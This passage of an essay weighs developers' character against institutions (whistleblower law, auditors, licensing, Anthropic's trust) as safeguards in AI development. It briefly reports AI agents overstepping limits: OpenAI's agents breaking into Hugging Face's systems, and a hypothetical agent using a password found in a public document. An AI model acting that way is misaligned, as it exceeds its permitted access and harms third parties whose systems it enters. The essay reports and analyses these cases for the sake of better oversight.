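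Developers with concerns may now have fewer ethics specialists to ask. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that positions focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Technical compliance jobs grew rapidly over this period, which would have reduced the ethics share even if no ethics jobs had been lost, so the drop does not show how many disappeared. Developers can also take concerns to compliance staff, who are probably most useful when a release breaks a rule and less useful when the rules do not settle what to do.

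### When the answer is no

Four of Griffin's interviewees described ethical distress. Three of them left the team or the company as a result. They said they had nowhere to go for help and that whistleblowing was not a realistic option.

Developers' accounts of distress describe several obstacles to raising concerns. One data scientist was "pretty sure" what a project needed, but the company had already made commitments to customers, and the team's goal became making the product "look good on paper" and releasing it on time. The data scientist feared a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they went to the press, and ridicule or dismissal if they went to senior management. When another developer noticed that a bank's credit model lent much less to women than to men, their manager replied, "it is what it is."

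A deep learning specialist could not make a proper argument because raising an ethical question without proof was very difficult, and getting proof required access to the system, which the company controlled. The specialist objected anyway, achieved nothing, came to seem "adversarial" and changed teams. The fourth developer stayed, partly because the team had handled other ethical issues well, but thought that anyone who broke a company's rules would probably never work in the industry again.

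Four people are too few to show what usually happens. Even if they were a random sample of developers in distress, three departures out of four would be compatible with a true departure rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The interviewees were also an unusual group, since 22 of the 40 had doctorates, and someone who had quietly given up on ethics would have had little reason to volunteer.

The interviews may also have missed some cases of distress because the researchers asked whether developers had been "not sure what the ethical thing to do was". A developer who had been sure, and had lost the argument, could truthfully answer no. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) describes a survey with a more direct question, in which 68 of the 181 software practitioners who answered (38%) said they had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. Some may have refused successfully,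 and others may have been wrong about the software, but the result suggests that more than four in 40 developers find themselves at odds with their employers.

More recent interviews had similar results. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises a conference paper, *Who Governs the Builders?*, for which lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". This is close to ethical distress, but is more a lasting condition than a single episode.

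The engineers blamed tick-box compliance, commercial deadlines and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu adds that in their organisations raising concerns "costs you professionally". The paper's term for the result is "compliance theatre", in which an organisation produces the documents of ethical practice without consistently doing what they describe. The team that filled in its templates for clients is a good example. The university's announcement doesn't include the number of interviewees or how Vlasceanu found them, so the study is evidence that such workplaces exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers plan a larger survey.

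Some researchers have no decision to object to because nobody consults them. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* discusses civilian AI research that ends up in military and surveillance systems, and argues that researchers often cannot influence how others use their work. Courage would not help these researchers much, except in deciding whether to do or publish the work.

### Companies that invite challenge

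Some employees describe very different workplaces. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 people at five UK technology businesses. One value the firms shared was, in the researchers' paraphrase, to "challenge the status quo". An employee said that colleagues "constantly are calling out decisions that we make internally", and others said they could ask questions that might seem stupid.

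The interviews suggest how a company can make it easier for employees to speak up. One junior employee had a manager who was not an expert in the field and asked questions openly. The manager's humility made it easier for the employee to admit ignorance and ask questions too. Maile and colleagues interpret such people as exemplars, whom others admire and imitate until the behaviour becomes a habit. This is close to Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtue. It depends on managers practising the values on the company's posters, and a graduate recruit at one firm dismissed its values as "corporate garb".

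This is encouraging, but weak evidence of what happens when developers object to a dangerous product. The researchers recruited through each firm's human resources staff or senior directors and presented the project in terms of "character strengths" and "values", which they accept may have invited favourable answers. Only 13 of the 30 participants worked in engineering. The firms were an internet provider, two software companies, a digital services company and a recruitment start-up, and none of them resembles a frontier AI lab.

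Many of the examples also involved curiosity or new ideas, where a challenge carries little risk. Some employees had never been in serious conflict with their firm's values, and one had never refused an instruction on ethical grounds and then been told to carry it out, so their willingness to challenge had not been tested in the way that Griffin's distressed developers' had. Teamwork, another shared value, could even discourage challenges. One employee described the culture as having "antibodies" against people with big egos, who would attract disapproving remarks in the corridor. If a tester objected to a release for the third time, colleagues might easily mistake them for someone with a big ego.

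The Oxford study appeared three years after Griffin's interviews, but its own interviews took place between June 2021 and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its contrast with the Manchester study therefore isn't evidence that workplaces have got worse. The findings more likely differ because the researchers spoke to different people in different companies and asked them different questions.

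Maile and colleagues explain why culture matters even where a company has detailed safety rules. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and "will likely solicit" internal and external feedback first. An engineer with doubts would depend on those two people asking for feedback and on colleagues feeling free to answer honestly.

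### Objecting in public

Staff at leading AI companies have sometimes made their objections public, usually when leaving. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

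In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the debate, reports that a wider discussion of AI safety followed, in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented a plan for more cautious development. Coxon may have affected the plan's timing more than its content, since it came only days after the resignation and probably took longer than that to prepare. Anthropic also faced other growing pressures.

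David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, announced in October 2026, is the best documented of these cases. He had worked there for three and a half years and led transparency work on the safety team. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation, he mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

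Robinson's example was that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That does not answer his objection, which was to the method of continually making improvements after things go wrong.

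| Case | What they challenged | Route | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | products taking priority over safety; pressure on what staff published | public criticism on or after leaving | their positions | OpenAI disbanded Leike's team |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | the risks the companies were taking | resignation and public warning | his position | a plan for more cautious development, for which he may deserve some credit |
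| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | trial and error as a safety method | resignation and essay | his position | OpenAI defended its record |

Outsiders can't easily judge how much a developer sacrifices by raising concerns. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Resigning is easier for someone who no longer needs a salary, so this is a reasonable question about courage, though it has no bearing on whether the criticism is correct. The difference in wealth also means that these cases provide little evidence about an engineer on an ordinary salary, such as the one who feared a lawsuit.

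OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, saying that they had handled sensitive information without following its procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that whether such a serious step was justified depended greatly on the kind of information, as 爱范儿 reports. No public evidence shows that the three had raised objections, and Bot Mutiny notes no reported connection with Robinson's departure. OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss them, but without more details the remaining staff cannot tell whether it punished carelessness or dissent. Some may become more careful with sensitive information and also more reluctant to dissent.

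### What outsiders do not see

Public resignations are a poor guide to how many AI developers are willing to challenge their superiors. Suppose that 100 people at each of two companies have a serious concern. At the first, 90 raise it, managers resolve 80 of the cases, and two of the remaining ten people resign publicly. At the second, only ten raise it, managers resolve none of the cases, and two people resign publicly. Outsiders see two resignations at each company, even though staff at the first were nine times as likely to speak up and usually got their concerns resolved.

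*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* describes how incentives and structures can discourage employees from raising ethical issues even when no one forbids it. An engineer who learns that objecting hurts their chances of promotion may say nothing for years, and to a colleague this silence looks the same as having no objection.

Successful challenges are nearly as hard to see, because a company has little reason to announce that an employee stopped it from making a mistake. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the public did not learn whether someone had to argue for the decision or everyone agreed from the start. Robinson may have won or lost many arguments over 12 launches, but only his departure became news.

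The cases that become public come from a narrow group of famous companies and people whom newspapers want to publish, while the developer who changed teams at an unnamed firm appears only in an anonymous interview. When a critic resigns because raising concerns has failed, the company loses someone who might have objected to the next release, and their colleagues see what objecting led to.

### A lack of judgement or a lack of power

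Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers want to act well and have considerable freedom to do so, but lack ethical skill specific to their field. Vlasceanu concludes almost the opposite: the engineers know and care, but their organisations stop them, and "Training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference."

Her interviews support the first part of this better than the last. She did not compare trained engineers with untrained ones. The problems her interviewees identified were familiar, and recognising them takes less than practical wisdom. An engineer may know that automated lending can be unfair without being able to judge how much accuracy a bank should give up to make it fairer. People also tend to blame their circumstances for their failures, and an interview about obstacles at work makes that easy to do. The data scientist who saw no concerns in a project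 would probably not have reported a lack of awareness to an interviewer.

Griffin and colleagues' conclusion has the opposite weakness. Most of the situations they heard about were dilemmas, where better judgement could help, but they had asked about uncertainty. The four cases of distress do not fit their conclusion. The developer who noticed the difference in lending to women understood the problem and reported it. More training would have helped them argue their case better, but their manager was not interested in it.

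The right explanation therefore seems to depend on the kind of problem. When a fault is fairly clear, as in the lending case, developers more often appear to lack power. When the difficulty is how much risk to accept or whose interests should come first, many of them do not know what to do and have nobody suitable to ask. Safety decisions at frontier companies include both kinds of problem. Pressure also affects developers' judgement, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic that February, on the constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma had seen it "within myself" as well as in the organisation.

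An example with invented numbers shows how much the weakest step matters. Suppose developers notice 80% of serious problems, judge 80% of those correctly and speak up about 50% of the ones they judge correctly, and managers act on 20% of these objections. Then only 6.4% of the problems lead to a change (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). Perfect judgement would raise this to 8%, but if managers acted on 50% of the objections, it would rise to 16%. If developers instead judged badly and managers listened well, training would do more good than reform.

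The steps also affect one another. Developers who see objections succeed will probably raise more of them and look harder for problems, so more responsive managers could improve the earlier steps too. But those managers would also act on more mistaken objections. Developers' judgement matters more when they have more power to stop a release, which is a reason to improve their judgement and management's responsiveness together.

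Managers also count as AI developers here, and what looks to an engineer like a lack of power may be a manager's lack of judgement or courage. The manager who said "it is what it is" could at least have asked why the model lent less to women. Perhaps that manager had already raised the problem with superiors and been overruled. The Manchester researchers plan to survey engineers. Interviews with the managers who rejected engineers' objections would help show how often those managers could have decided differently.

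## The case for relying on institutions instead

Even if the managers who rejected engineers' objections could have decided differently, nobody had the power to make them do so. Critics of the appeal to character think this is the main problem, and would rather change what companies and developers are required to do. They tend not to distinguish between their several arguments, some of which are much better than others.

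### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" among public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). In an AI company, ten teams might each approve one part of a system, and each part might have a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Every team could be right that its own part is good enough. But if the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one serious flaw is nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Unless it is somebody's job to add up the risks, the company takes on that combined risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

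An advocate of virtue can reply that responsible engineers care what happens to their work after they hand it over, and would ask who is assessing the overall risk. Thompson held officials personally responsible for what they contributed, and rejected both the view that the person at the top carries all the blame and the view that it belongs to the group as a whole. So the argument supports giving a named person the job of assessing the overall risk, and that person will need good judgement to do it.

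### Competition and pay

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" will reduce the harm from AI. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, whatever the character of its staff.

Something similar can happen inside a company. Suppose half of its engineers object when they see reason to, half never do, and the silent ones are twice as likely to be promoted at each round. After three rounds, only one in nine of the engineers promoted every time is an objector, even though nobody has become less brave. A course in courage for new recruits would barely affect who runs the company.

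OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that having people who speak up is not enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Some staff evidently had the character to warn their superiors, who were free to ignore them.

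The best reply is that executives set the incentives, so a better executive could set better ones. OpenAI's cancelled release and Anthropic's pause show that companies can hold back in a competitive market, at least for a time. Liability, Pascal's remedy, gives even a selfish manager a reason to be careful, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Competition is still a good argument against relying on character alone, because it wears down good executives too, and their successors may be worse.

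### Virtue as publicity

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that ethics in the technology industry is vague and toothless, concentrates on individual engineers and product design, and serves companies' incentives. Companies can then use ethical language to deflect criticism and resist regulation, which critics call ethics-washing. The complaint about individual engineers also applies to the virtue proposal, because training engineers in a virtue such as courage implies that the engineers were the problem.

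Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, follow the money. They describe how companies set up ethics boards, hire ethics teams and sponsor research, which leaves people who work on AI ethics financially dependent on the organisations they want to hold to account. They include themselves in the wider problem. Their book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from an academy of social sciences, and they admit to having noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". (The academy gets most of its money from government grants and its fellows' subscriptions, so this was not industry money.)

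Virtue may be a useful trait even if people misuse the word. A company might hire a safety tester to impress journalists, and the tester might still find a dangerous fault. Also, most of the things Phan and colleagues list are institutions. An ethics board with no power to stop a release is as good for publicity as a speech about integrity, and may be more convincing. The objection is therefore a reason to ask what any arrangement, including boards and training courses, has prevented.

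### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have worked fairly well. He finds four things missing:

1. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them a duty of loyalty, while AI developers work for companies with commercial aims and often never meet the people their systems affect.
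2. Medicine has a long history from which its norms of good conduct have grown.
3. Doctors have tested ways of turning principles into practice, including precedents from earlier cases.
4. Doctors answer to courts and professional bodies that can punish them.

Mittelstadt's criticism of AI principles, which advocates of virtue often cite, also applies in part to virtue. He argues that AI development lacks medicine's common aims and long professional history. These gaps are as much a problem for virtue, which also needs a shared purpose and experienced people to learn from. Institutions are best placed to fill another gap he identifies, the lack of legal and professional accountability, as disciplinary bodies partly do in accountancy.

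One can reply that doctors had to build medicine's professional bodies, and that some of them must have cared about good practice before anyone could punish bad practice. This seems historically right, but building those bodies may have taken generations, and AI companies are making consequential release decisions now.

### Depending on someone's goodwill

The deepest objection to relying on developers' character has its theoretical basis in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), a book about political freedom in general. Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does, and the slave has to hope that he stays kind. People who live with the risks of an AI model are in a milder version of this position if their safety depends on the good character of its developers. They did not choose the developers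 and cannot dismiss them or make them explain their decisions.

Pettit's argument applies even if the developers are excellent, so better training cannot answer it. An advocate of character training could reply that people care more about being safe than about having a right to complain, and that accountability can make decisions worse, for example when a government wants a faster release than the company does. Both points are fair, but they show only that accountability is different from safety. A virtuous developer who was persuaded by Pettit's argument would presumably welcome outside control, and the public's rights would then come from that control rather than from the developer's virtue.

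### Whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, protects developers who report a danger. The European Union has had a general directive protecting whistleblowers since 2019, and its AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

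| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force since January 2026 | covers the AI Act since August 2026 | a proposal |
| Who has protection | employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff | employees and contractors |
| What they can report | a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | a breach of the AI Act | a breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
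| Internal channel | anonymous, with monthly updates, at large developers | at employers with 50 or more workers, with feedback within three months | none required |

In California, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from making reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also pass reports to their directors and officers at least every quarter. These are considerable gains for someone like the data scientist who feared a lawsuit, but the act's list of protected recipients does not include the press, which the data scientist had thought of going to.

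The act's scope is narrow in other ways. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who finds that a credit model lends less to women would have to rely on California's older labour law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team who hears something alarming at lunch may have no protection under the new act.

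The European directive covers many more people. They can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Their motives, which matter in virtue ethics, don't affect their protection as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true.

The federal bill would give contractors and staff in other states protection that California's act does not. It looked unlikely to pass in the autumn of 2026, when, according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and President Donald Trump still opposed it. Duball also reports that lawyers suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face have cited California's law.

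All these measures restrain the employer, but they do not oblige a frightened engineer to speak or a company to cancel a release. Winning a retaliation case can take years, and afterwards the engineer may have to find work among people who remember it. The engineer also has to judge whether a danger is "substantial" before knowing whether a court would agree. If a team agrees on how risky a release is but not on whether the risk is tolerable, its members probably have nothing to report, because nobody has broken a law or hidden a danger.

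### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

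According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

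Strictly speaking, the accord compels nothing. Trump called it "morally binding", which makes it a promise that depends on its signatories' character. Basu notes that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Even so, the promise is public and has a date, so journalists can check on it in January, and an engineer who wants a proper audit can now point to the chief executive's signature.

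The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor can check whether a company tests its models for biological risks as often as it promised, but this doesn't show whether it promised enough, so a company with low standards could get an excellent report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' own work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.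 Both writers work in the business and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but their reasoning is sound.

Suppose half of all models have a serious fault. A careful auditor finds 80% of the faults and a careless one finds 20%, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the careful auditor lowers the chance that the model is faulty from 50% to about 17%, while one from the careless auditor lowers it only to about 44%. The two reports may look the same to the public, and the careless audit is cheaper and less likely to delay a launch.

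Rules could narrow this gap by setting standards for auditors' qualifications and methods. Auditors would still face what Desai regards as the real test, when they find something serious and the client disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. They must then be willing to challenge the client and risk losing a large fee. Having a regulator appoint and pay auditors would reduce the courage they need, and is probably the most useful single change to the accord.

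### Licensing

A government could require companies to get a license before releasing a powerful model, or it could license individuals, as most countries do with doctors. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license companies for work above a certain level of capability. The United States has stayed with self-regulation instead, and the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems without licensing the people who build them.

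A company licence would compel more than any of the measures above, because the regulator could stop a release before it did harm. The regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and its officials would be as normatively uncertain as Anthropic's staff were. But they would have the standing to make that decision, as did the city councils that banned face recognition. They would depend heavily on the company's engineers to explain the model, including the results the company would prefer to leave out.

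If only a licensed engineer could sign a safety report, and could lose the licence for signing a false one, a manager would find it harder to replace someone who refused to sign. The manager could still look for a licensed engineer who was easier to persuade.

Licensing has a discouraging record in software. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. American states later offered a licensing exam in software engineering through their national council of examiners, but the council dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in about six years. Few employers required the licence, so engineers had little reason to get one. This failure shows that a voluntary licence attracts hardly anyone, but it is little evidence of how a compulsory one would fare. The ACM's objection that licensing was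 premature is harder to dismiss, because an exam needs settled knowledge to test, and methods for judging whether a frontier model is safe change from year to year.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Companies can also build their own institutions, and Anthropic has tried harder than most. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, discloses who will control the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders will keep this vote even if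 they each give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do. They will lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives arguments for and against Anthropic's governance structure. One argument in favour is that it could protect long-term research from investors who want quicker returns. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company could vote out the directors if they disliked a long delay to a profitable model. Anthropic's shareholders could not, and its trustees would not lose money on their own shares if a release had to wait. Removing this source of pressure should also improve the judgement of whoever makes the decision.

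One objection is that the structure protects bad judgement just as well as good judgement. The other shareholders together hold 49.9% of the vote, so they can never outvote the founders. If the seven founders settle their own disagreements by majority, four people can decide the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust is a weaker check than it looks, because the founders and employees can together overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust resembles a body for good governance more than one for AI safety. That will matter more once enough founders have left that the trust is in charge.

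Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not people who are merely at risk from a model, and in a listed company those shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The November pause on general releases illustrates what the structure allows. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The filing turned out to be a poor guide to what the company's leaders would do, though in this case the surprise was reassuring. But the public had no right to the pause and has no right to be consulted before it ends.

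On balance, the structure seems better for safety than ordinary shareholder control, provided the founders are as careful as they say. It does almost nothing to answer Pettit's objection, but neither would shareholder control, which represents people with money in the company rather than people at risk from its models. A regulator with power over releases would come much closer to answering it, and could exist alongside the trust.

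### What rules leave open

Defenders of virtue can object to every institution above with McDowell's point that no set of rules covers every case. Under the White House accord, companies should make sure that their models do not "access technical systems in unintended ways". An agent that finds a password in a public document and uses it to finish its task may have done this, or may only have been resourceful, so someone on the internal team has to decide whether to record it.

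Supporters of institutions can answer that developers need not make these judgements, because courts and regulators fill such gaps all the time, publish their reasons and allow appeals. This is a good answer for questions that reach a court, but most never will, because the person who first sees the agent use the password decides whether to mention it.

Reporting channels have the same weakness. Directors who read an empty quarterly summary cannot tell whether staff had no concerns or did not trust the promise of anonymity. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, so people of ordinary courage can do it, which is a large improvement on a system that relies on exceptional courage. But legal protection still relies on some people noticing problems and wanting to report them.

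Strict enforcement could also make people less honest. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That is reasonable to tell a chief executive, but an engineer who has just made an embarrassing mistake may take the warning as a reason to hide it.

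### A just culture

Aviation has a partial solution called "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. Staff do not face punishment for honest mistakes they report, but they do for recklessness or deliberate violations. The EU wrote the idea into its 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents. The regulation protects actions in keeping with a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence or wilful violations. In the United States, pilots can report incidents to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator will usually waive its penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

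Denmark is an example of what this can do. A 2001 change in the law let its air traffic controllers report their mistakes in confidence and without punishment. They filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation industry working group. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, so the promise not to punish cannot explain the whole increase. Nor does the increase prove that flying became safer. But controllers are very unlikely to have suddenly made 65 times as many mistakes, so they must previously have left most of them unreported.

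Reason suggested deciding whom to blame by asking whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. An AI company could apply this test to the accidental penalty in Google's training run and ask how the mistake got past the checks. The test could also have helped after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. If the company had already published where it drew the line between error and misconduct, the remaining staff would have had a better idea of whether they could safely dissent.

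The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between honest mistakes and recklessness matters more than where it falls. A manager who missed a warning has an interest in calling the engineer reckless. An outside panel would be fairer, so a just culture would still depend on an institution.

A just culture, like professional discipline, handles mistakes better than disputes about values. If a team honestly weighs the risks before releasing a model and somebody then misuses it, the team may not have made an error. Punishing the team for the outcome would teach everyone at the company to avoid responsibility. Reviewers could judge only how the team reached its decision, and to do that they need people who were willing to object at the time.

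### Virtues of organisations

Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between character and institutions by ascribing virtues to organisations. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2010), Miranda Fricker argues that a group can have a virtue that is not just the sum of its members' virtues if they jointly commit to a good aim and reliably act on it. For example, a testing team might be humble as a team because it sends every report to an outsider for criticism, even though several testers are vain. Wilders and Martínez de Rituerto de Troya similarly treat practical wisdom as something people exercise together rather than alone.

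The management scholar Muel Kaptein turned the idea into a questionnaire in 2008, with 58 questions for employees about eight "corporate ethical virtues". These include clear expectations, managers who set a good example, and enough time and money to do the job responsibly. Two others are "discussability", the chance to raise ethical issues openly, and "sanctionability", the likelihood that bad conduct is punished. Because these are features of a workplace, the questionnaire avoids the awkwardness of having people rate their own humility. The answers may still be unreliable, since employees may be reluctant to criticise an employer who might see them.

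Virtue in an organisation differs from good procedure in one way, although a sceptic will say it is only a flattering name for the same thing. A company can have a procedure for dissent and quietly stop following it when a rival announces a launch date, whereas an organisation with the virtue would keep to it. That can only be because enough of its members care about the procedure and insist on it. Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that activities with their own standards of excellence, such as medicine, need institutions to survive, that institutions are always drawn towards money, power and status, and that only people with courage, justice and truthfulness can resist this.

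An organisation's virtue does not answer Pettit's objection, because the public still has to trust the company. Letting outsiders check that virtue would help. The auditors the six companies are hiring could ask safety staff Kaptein's questions in confidence and give the answers to the board committee. If the number of staff who feel able to raise a concern fell sharply, that would be a good reason to check a model for problems before releasing it, though it would not prove there were any.
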